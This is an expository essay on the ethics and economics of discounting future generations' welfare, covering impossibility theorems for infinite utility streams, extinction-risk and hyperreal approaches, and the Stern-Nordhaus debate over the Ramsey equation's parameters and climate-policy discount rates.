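Equal treatment, as defined here, covers exchanges among any finite number of generations, but it cannot cover every rearrangement of an infinite number. The stream (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) has infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so one can rearrange it into (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, …). No generation is worse off in the second stream and infinitely many are better off, so respect for every improvement requires ranking it above the first, while equal treatment of every rearrangement would require ranking the two equally.

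Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that no complete and consistent ranking can combine even the limited form of equal treatment with respect for every improvement and continuity. Continuity is the condition to question, because someone who cares equally about all generations has good reason to reject what it implies. Since (1, 0, 0, …) is better than (0, 0, 0, …), continuity requires it also to be better than (ε, ε, ε, …) for some small enough positive ε. One generation's gain of 1 then outweighs a small gain to every generation for ever, although the small gains add up to more than 1 after about 1/ε generations.

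Basu and Mitra (2003), in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity*, proved that no numerical index, continuous or not, can satisfy both equal treatment and respect for every improvement. Suppose the generations are matched one-to-one with the fractions between 0 and 1. For each number r between 0 and 1, let stream r give a utility of 1 to the generations whose fractions are below r, and 0 to the rest. Raising one more generation from 0 to 1 must raise the index, which leaves a gap between the old value and the new one. If s is greater than r, stream s gives 1 to every generation that stream r does, and to infinitely many others. Equal treatment allows the extra 1 in the improved stream r to be moved to one of those others without changing the index, so stream s must have a higher index than even the improved stream r. The gaps for different values of r therefore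 never overlap, and each must contain a different fraction. This is impossible, because there are more values of r than there are fractions.

Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero extended the result in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (2007), showing that no numerical index can preserve the overtaking criterion.

A ranking does not need an index, and Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings with equal treatment and respect for every improvement exist. But nobody can write one down. William Zame, Luc Lauwers and Ram Sewak Dubey showed that proving their existence requires the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assert that a set exists without giving a rule for its members. *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams* (Greinecker and Nielsen, 2025) explains that the weaker version of the axiom, which suffices for almost all of economics,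 is not enough. It also corrects Zame's claim that any strict ranking with equal treatment must leave a huge set of pairs without a winner, by proving the existence of one in which two streams drawn at random almost never tie. This proof also uses the axiom of choice, so it does not give governments a ranking they could apply.

### From the theorems to discounting

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, had reached discounting more directly. He assumed continuity, sensitivity (changing consumption in some period can matter) and stationarity (if two programmes have the same first period, removing it and bringing the rest forward does not change their order). From these assumptions he derived impatience, a preference for having better things sooner, for broad classes of consumption programmes. In the simplest case, where one adds up utilities, stationarity means that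 the weight on utility changes by the same factor from each period to the next. Continuity requires that factor to be less than 1, because otherwise a tiny gain repeated for ever would outweigh any single gain.

Arrow called this a "crushing answer" to those who would not discount. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, who quote him in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* (2018), point out that Koopmans was analysing a single consumer and used an endless horizon to avoid the complications of ageing and death. Diamond told Stern that such results should not settle whether to discount the welfare of future generations.

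Koopmans did apply them to growth in 1965, in his paper for the Pontifical Academy's *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, but he treated the conflict as a technical difficulty and looked for "a way out". He also thought the growth problem was too unfamiliar for anyone to choose a criterion before knowing what that criterion implied. His view counts equally against adopting zero discounting in advance and against adopting a positive δ because a theorem seems to require it.

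The theorems show that attractive conditions conflict, and they leave open which one to give up. Every method sacrifices something:

| Method | Treats generations equally | Respects every improvement | Ranks every pair | Can be written down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted total | No | Yes | Yes, if utility is bounded | Yes |
| Long-run average | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Overtaking criterion | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
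| Svensson's ranking | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The average is the same for (1, 1, 1, …) and (0, 1, 1, …), and for some streams it does not converge. Discounting gives up equal treatment, which Ramsey thought it indefensible to abandon. Someone who already doubts that condition may accept this, but the theorems give no one else a reason to discount.

The need for a finite total does not determine the size of δ, the rate of pure time discounting. If utility is bounded, any positive rate makes the total finite. Even a rate of 0.0001 per cent a year would do so, while leaving utility a century from now with 99.99 per cent of its present weight. The need for a finite total therefore cannot justify a rate of 1 or 2 per cent. And if utility could grow for ever at 2 per cent a year, a δ of 1 per cent would still leave the total infinite.

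### Extinction as a cure

Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern avoid the conflict by allowing that the future may end. They imagine an impartial person who chooses for society without knowing who she will be, or whether she will exist at all, and from this they derive the rule that utility should be weighted by the chance of survival.

Chichilnisky and colleagues need to assume that each person's utility lies between fixed limits and that the expected number of people who will ever live is finite. The second assumption holds with a constant population and an extinction rate of 0.1 per cent a year, because humanity can then expect to last another 1,000 years. If population instead grew by 0.05 per cent a year until extinction, the expected number of people would still be finite, the same as over 2,000 years at today's population. With growth of 0.1 per cent a year or more, it would be infinite.

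If the extinction rate falls fast enough to leave even a 1 per cent chance that humanity survives for ever, the expected length of the future is infinite. Aschenbrenner and Trammell's model of growth and safety allows this outcome. So the more hopeful one is about reducing extinction risk, the less one can rely on that risk to keep the total finite.

Ord adds that the expected future can again be infinite even if the extinction rate is constant, as long as people are unsure what it is. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and 1 per cent a year. The chance of surviving 10,000 years is then about 1 per cent, and the chance of surviving 100,000 years is about 0.1 per cent. Each time the period becomes ten times as long, the chance of surviving it falls about tenfold, so each extension adds about 230 expected years and the total grows without limit. The infinity comes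 entirely from rates close to zero. If the rate were known to be at least one in a billion a year, the expected future would be only about 1,600 years. But we could not tell one in a billion from one in a trillion using any record of human survival, so anyone who relies on extinction risk to keep the total finite has to rule out the smaller rates on other grounds.

### Giving infinite totals different values

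Ord proposes keeping the infinite totals and measuring them with the hyperreals, a richer set of numbers that includes infinite numbers of different sizes. Each hyperreal is represented by an endless sequence of ordinary numbers, and the sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents the infinite number ω. Ord represents a stream's value by the sequence of its running totals. The running totals of (1, 1, 1, …) are 1, 2, 3, …, so it is worth ω, while (2, 2, 2, …) is worth 2ω and (0, 1, 1, …) is worth ω − 1. Every improvement to a stream raises its value, and rearranging finitely many generations leaves its value unchanged.

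Basu and Mitra's theorem does not apply to this method because the theorem concerns ordinary numbers. There is a fraction between any two ordinary numbers, but none between ω − 1 and ω. Because the method gives futures values as well as an order, a planner can also weight those values by probability. For example, a 50 per cent chance of a future worth 2ω, with nothing otherwise, is worth ω. Ord acknowledges the drawback that any fixed chance of an infinite future, however small, outweighs every finite benefit. He suspects that the remedy is to limit how much morality can demand of people, rather than to change the values.

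The hyperreals do not settle the comparisons that the overtaking criterion leaves open. Two sequences represent the same hyperreal if they agree at a "large" set of positions, and there are many ways to choose which sets count as large. The running total of (3, 0, 4, 0, …) minus that of (2, 2, 2, …) is 1, −1, 1, −1, …. The first stream is better by 1 if the odd positions form a large set and worse by 1 if the even positions do. Nothing about the two streams favours either choice, and nobody can specify a complete set of such choices. The rankings that hold under every choice are exactly those given by the overtaking criterion.

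Delay also lowers value. Putting a zero in front of (1, 2, 3, …) gives (0, 1, 2, 3, …), which is worth ω less, although every original utility still occurs one period later. This loss doesn't depend on time preference. Subtracting 1 from every period's utility in the original stream produces the same result, so anyone who respects every improvement has to rank the delayed stream lower. For a constant stream, the loss is tiny relative to the total. If each period is a year, postponing (1, 1, 1, …) by a century reduces its value from ω to ω − 100, whereas a planner with a δ of 1 per cent would count the same delay as a loss of about 63 per cent of the stream's value.

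## The Ramsey equation in the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus

In 2006 the Stern Review, a report by a team of British government economists led by Nicholas Stern, applied Sidgwick's view of the future to the question of how much the world should spend now to limit climate change. It gave the utility of later generations full weight, apart from a small allowance for the chance of extinction. It concluded that unchecked climate change would do as much harm as losing at least 5 per cent of world output every year for ever, and that strong action would cost about 1 per cent. Economists using earlier models had mostly recommended starting with small cuts in emissions and making deeper ones as the world got richer. William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who had built the best known of those models, replied within weeks that the discount rate accounted for most of the difference.

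### Both sides' numbers

The Ramsey equation puts the consumption discount rate at δ + ηg. Stern's team set δ at 0.1 per cent and η at 1, and expected consumption per person to grow by 1.3 per cent a year, which gives a rate of 1.4 per cent. Nordhaus (2007), in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, set δ at 1.5 per cent and η at 2, which gives 5.5 per cent with growth of about 2 per cent. At Stern's rate, 100 units of consumption a century from now are worth about 25 units today. At Nordhaus's rate they are worth about half a unit, so the same future damage would justify only about a fiftieth of the spending to prevent it.

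Less of this gap comes from δ than one might expect:

| Values used | Discount rate | Worth today of 100 units in a century |
|---|---|---|
| Stern's | 1.4% | 25 |
| Stern's, with δ at 1.5% | 2.8% | 6.3 |
| Stern's, with η at 2 | 2.7% | 7.0 |
| Stern's, with both changes | 4.1% | 1.8 |
| Nordhaus's, with growth at 2% | 5.5% | 0.5 |

Doubling η raises the discount rate almost as much as raising δ to 1.5 per cent does. Someone who rejects pure time discounting has no reason to object to doubling η, because η concerns how rich people are, not when they live.

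### Nordhaus's case

Nordhaus wants the values in a climate model to reproduce the observed return on capital, growth of consumption and amount people save. In his first response, *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006), he argued that δ and η therefore cannot be chosen separately. Suppose capital earns 5 per cent and consumption grows by 2 per cent. The Ramsey equation then requires a δ of 3 per cent if η is 1, or an η of 2.5 if δ is zero. Stern's team combined a low δ with a low η, so their discount rate was far below the return on capital.

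Nordhaus cares about the return on investment because cutting emissions competes with other ways of helping later generations. In a century, £1 grows to about £131 at 5 per cent and about £4 at 1.4 per cent. He argues that a generation that wants to help its descendants would do better to invest first in factories, education and research on clean technology, and make deep cuts in emissions later. He calls this gradual tightening the climate-policy ramp.

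Nordhaus tested the argument with his own model, DICE, which combines a Ramsey growth model with a simple model of the climate. For each set of parameter values, DICE gives an optimal carbon price, the charge per ton of carbon at which the cost of avoiding one more ton equals the harm avoided.

| Calculation | δ | η | Carbon price in 2005, per ton of carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DICE run | 3%, falling slowly | 1 | $17.12 |
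| DICE with Stern's δ | 0.1% | 1 | $159 |
| DICE with Stern's δ and a matching η | 0.1% | 2.25 | $19.55 |
| Stern Review, using another model | 0.1% | 1 | $311 |

(A ton of carbon produces about 3.7 tons of carbon dioxide, so $311 is about $85 per ton of carbon dioxide.)

Adopting Stern's near-zero δ alone raised the carbon price in Nordhaus's model ninefold. But when Nordhaus kept that δ and raised η until the model again matched observed returns, the price fell almost to its original level. So a near-zero δ does not by itself justify drastic action on climate change, and one can defend a gradual policy without counting later people's utility for less. Nordhaus gave η more prominence in the final article. In the working paper's abstract, he attributes Stern's conclusions to the near-zero discount rate alone, whereas in the journal's abstract he attributes them to that rate "combined with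 a specific utility function".

The final article also contains Nordhaus's best-known example, in which scientists discover a wrinkle in the climate system that will permanently reduce consumption by 0.1 per cent, starting in 2200. He calculated that, on the Review's assumptions, people today should be willing to give up 56 per cent of one year's world consumption to remove it.

One can check the figure by hand. When η is 1, losing 0.1 per cent of consumption reduces a rich person's utility by as much as a poor person's, so the weight on each year depends only on δ, not on growth. With δ at 0.1 per cent a year, all the years after 2200 together count for as much as about 820 years today. A loss of 0.1 per cent in each of them adds up to 0.82 on the logarithmic scale, the same as giving up 56 per cent of consumption for one year. Delaying the damage until 2400 would only lower the 56 per cent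 to 49 per cent.

Nordhaus thought such results absurd. The justified sacrifice is so large partly because the damage, though tiny each year, lasts for centuries. It is harder to accept that people today should make this sacrifice for the people of 2200, who on the Review's own forecast would be about twelve times as rich. With η at 2 and δ still at 0.1 per cent, the justified sacrifice falls from 56 per cent of a year's consumption to about half of 1 per cent. The example is therefore a much better argument against an η of 1 than against a δ near zero.

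The same point applies to the Review's main forecast. Nordhaus noted that consumption per person would rise from $7,600 to $94,000 by 2200 without climate damage, or to $81,000 in the Review's high-damage case. He did not find it "ethically compelling" to ask the present generation to make sacrifices for people that much richer.

### Stern's replies

Stern's team treated the choice of δ as an ethical question, which the return on capital cannot settle. That return reflects how people alive today trade consumption now against consumption later, mostly within their own lives, and people born in 2150 take no part in today's markets. Stern (2014), in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change Paper 2*, accuses his critics of "overlooking problems with market information". For example, firms do not pay for the damage their emissions do, so their reported profits overstate what their investments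 contribute to society.

Stern's rate can also differ from the market return without contradiction, since the two have to be equal only along an optimal path. If capital earns 5 per cent and the right discount rate is 1.4 per cent, the world is saving too little. But then it should save more in every form, and emissions cuts would still have to compete with investments earning 5 per cent. Nordhaus considered a compromise in which governments apply a low rate only to climate policy. He thought this was a roundabout way of limiting climate change and that setting the limit directly would be more honest.

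The case for investing elsewhere also faces Cowen and Parfit's objection that somebody has to pass the returns on to the people harmed. The money also has to be able to make up for what they lose. A richer Bangladesh could build sea walls, but more capital would not bring back an extinct species.

Stern also complains that his critics underrate the possible damage. In the Ramsey equation, g is the growth of consumption after climate damage, so severe damage lowers the discount rate. If consumption fell by 0.5 per cent a year for a century, a δ of 0.1 per cent and an η of 2 would give a discount rate of −0.9 per cent. A hundred units of consumption a century from now would then be worth about 247 today. A high η favours delay if people expect to get richer, but urgent action if they expect to get poorer.

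A single discount rate is not enough for damage that large, because the rate used to choose a policy itself depends on which policy is chosen. One has to compare the whole path of utility with and without the policy. Stern (2008), in *The Economics of Climate Change*, puts risk on a global scale at the centre of the problem and calls approaches that neglect it dangerous.

### Which market rate?

Nordhaus's method requires a market return to match, but there are several. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman stressed this problem in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), even though he thought Stern's δ and η were too low. He put the historical return after inflation at about 7 per cent a year for shares and about 1 per cent for short-term US government debt. A benefit of 100 units a century from now is worth about a tenth of a unit today if discounted at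 7 per cent, and 37 units if discounted at 1 per cent.

The usual explanation for the gap is that shares are risky, and one can add risk to the Ramsey equation by letting growth vary from year to year. But with δ, η, average growth and its yearly variation all set at 2 (per cent, except for η), the equation predicts a gap of only 0.1 percentage points. Economists call this failure the equity premium puzzle. Weitzman also solved for the values that would reproduce both returns, and got a δ of 151 per cent a year and an η of 150. Nobody believes these numbers, and they are a serious problem for anyone who wants to infer δ and η from investors' behaviour.

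Which return is relevant depends on when cutting emissions brings the most benefit. If climate damage is a fixed share of output, as most models assume, then preventing it is worth most when the economy has done well. That is also when shares pay most, so the return on shares is the right comparison. If the damage falls on coasts, farmland and wild nature, where losses depend little on progress in computing or medicine, the safe rate is a better comparison. Weitzman tried giving the two cases equal weight by averaging their present values, 0.1 and 37. The average is about 18 units today, which corresponds to a discount rate of 1.7 per cent. He did not defend the equal weights, but they show how easily one can get close to Stern's rate without an ethical premise about δ.

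Quiggin (2006), in *The equity premium and the Stern Review*, also thinks it reasonable to discount at the government bond rate while remaining highly averse to risk and inequality.

### Weitzman's argument from uncertainty

Even someone who favours the higher rates may be unsure of them. Suppose we think 1.4 per cent and 6 per cent are equally likely to be the right rate. Weitzman points out that we should again average the present values rather than the rates. A hundred units in a century are worth about 25 today at the lower rate and 0.25 at the higher. The average is about 12.5, which corresponds to a rate of about 2 per cent, whereas averaging the rates gives 3.7 per cent. As the horizon gets longer, the effective rate falls towards the lowest rate we consider possible, because the higher rates contribute almost nothing to the average.

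He put more weight on catastrophe. He used the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to estimate a roughly 3 per cent chance that the world would warm by more than 6°C within a century. Nobody has experienced such a world, so nobody can say with confidence how bad it would be or how quickly the probabilities fall as the outcomes get worse.

With falling marginal utility, this ignorance can dominate the calculation. Suppose η is 2 and there is a 1 per cent chance that consumption drops to a tenth of its present level. An extra unit would then be worth 100 times as much as today, so this one possibility adds 1 to its expected value, about as much as all the ordinary outcomes together. A 0.1 per cent chance of a drop to a hundredth adds 10, and a 0.01 per cent chance of a drop to a thousandth adds 100. Each disaster is a tenth as likely as the last but makes the extra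 unit 100 times as valuable, so if the pattern continues, the total has no limit, and discounting at any ordinary δ does not make it finite. Weitzman proved a general version for cases where people have to estimate the probabilities from limited evidence.

Weitzman did not take the result literally. Read that way, it would justify giving up almost anything for a little more safety from climate change and other dangers. He thought that how far it applies depends on what else we know about the worst outcomes, and he wanted the critics to explain why they could ignore those outcomes. He advised raising carbon prices steadily, looking for early signs of catastrophe and studying emergency measures, such as putting particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Governments could then decide in ten or twenty years whether to do more.

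Weitzman suggested that Stern might be right for the wrong reasons, because he had expressed a fear of disaster through an implausibly low discount rate. Stern and his colleagues answered that the formal model was a small part of the Review, most of which dealt with the risks directly. That is a fair answer to the charge that they had neglected catastrophe, but it does not justify the model's figures, such as the $311 carbon price.

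### Does a near-zero δ demand too much saving?

Anyone who applies Stern's values to climate policy should be willing to apply them to saving in general, which was Ramsey's original question. The results look alarming in a simple economy where capital earns a constant return and produces all income. Dasgupta calculates in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that, with a return of 5 per cent, Stern's values imply saving 98 per cent of income. The values William Cline used in 1992 to argue for strong climate action, a δ of zero and an η of 1.5, imply saving 67 per cent. Nordhaus's 1994 values, a δ of 3 per cent and an η of 1, imply saving 40 per cent.

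Dasgupta and Nordhaus both cite Koopmans's warning against fixing δ before seeing what it implies, but they draw different lessons from it. Commenting on the Review in *Accounting for well-being*, Dasgupta accepts Stern's δ and blames the absurd saving rate on Stern's η. He argues that an η of 1 shows little concern for equality between people, so poorer generations would have to give up a great deal for richer ones. With δ still at 0.1 per cent, raising η to 4 would bring the required saving rate down to about 25 per cent. Getting the same result with an η of 1 would require a δ of 3.75 per cent, which would give utility a century from now about a fortieth of the weight of utility today.

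The economist Brad DeLong defended Stern's values by adding technical progress to Dasgupta's own example, in which the return is 4 per cent and optimal saving is 97.5 per cent of income. On Stern's values, consumption should grow by 3.9 per cent a year. If technical progress provides 3 points of this, saving has to provide only the other 0.9, which takes 22.5 per cent of income. DeLong called this result "far from absurd". Arnold Kling, who quotes him on Econlib, doubts that technical progress could be as fast as 3 per cent. With 1.3 per cent, the Review's forecast for growth in consumption, the same calculation gives a saving rate of 65 per cent, so DeLong's answer depends on an optimistic assumption.

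A stronger reply is that the return on capital falls as capital accumulates. A second computer adds less to an office worker's output than the first. Smith (2009), in *Stern, Climate Policy and Saving Rates*, shows how much this matters. Suppose 30 per cent of income goes to the owners of capital, 5 per cent of capital wears out each year, and technical progress makes output per person grow by 1.3 per cent a year. In the long run capital grows at the same rate as output, so each year people have to invest 6.3 per cent of the capital stock, 5 to replace what wears out and 1.3 for growth. On the optimal path the stock is also just large enough to bring its return, after wear, down to δ + ηg. Together these give

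**s = 0.3 × (5 + 1.3)/(5 + δ + 1.3η)**

with δ in per cent. Stern's values give saving of 29.5 per cent, and an η of 2 brings it down to 24.5. Nordhaus's δ of 1.5 per cent and η of 2 give about 21. Long-run saving can never exceed capital's share of income, here 30 per cent, however low δ is.

Smith then ran the 2007 version of DICE with Stern's values and found much the same, with saving never rising above 32 per cent of output. With an η of 2, which Stern said in 2008 he would have chosen with hindsight, it never rose above 26 per cent. Nordhaus had found that Stern's values would nearly double net saving and cut present consumption by 14 per cent, or $6 trillion a year. The two findings are compatible. If people consume 78 per cent of output, cutting consumption by 14 per cent raises total saving from 22 to about 33 per cent of output. Net saving rises by a much larger proportion because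 it excludes the saving that replaces worn-out capital.

A rise from 22 to 33 per cent would still be a heavy burden, especially in poor countries. This is a reason to choose a higher η, as Stern came to do, but only a weak reason to raise δ. A zero δ combined with an η near 1 fails Arrow's test, which requires a principle of saving to give acceptable results under any physically possible technology. That test is reasonable for a principle meant to hold in every conceivable economy, but a government choosing a climate policy needs only values that work in economies like its own.

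### Expert opinion and official rates

Economists have since moved closer to Stern on δ than the early reviews suggest. In *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Moritz Drupp and colleagues surveyed about 200 experts on discounting. The most commonly recommended value for δ was zero, the median was 0.5 per cent and the average was 1.1 per cent. The median recommendation for the long-run consumption discount rate was 2 per cent. Frikk Nesje and colleagues put similar questions to philosophers and reported in 2023 that the two professions supported similar climate policies for different reasons.

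Governments have mostly used higher rates. In 2003 the British Treasury built its standard rate of 3.5 per cent from the Ramsey equation, with growth of 2 per cent, an η of 1 and a δ of 1.5 per cent, which included an allowance for catastrophe. It applied lower rates to effects more than 30 years away. American officials have relied on market returns instead. Guidance from 2003 told federal agencies to use both 3 per cent, based on government bonds, and 7 per cent, based on the average return to private capital. The Biden administration replaced these with a main rate of 2 per cent in November 2023, after bond yields had fallen. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 guidance. Under that guidance, 100 units of consumption a century from now are worth about 5 units today at 3 per cent and about 0.1 at 7 per cent.
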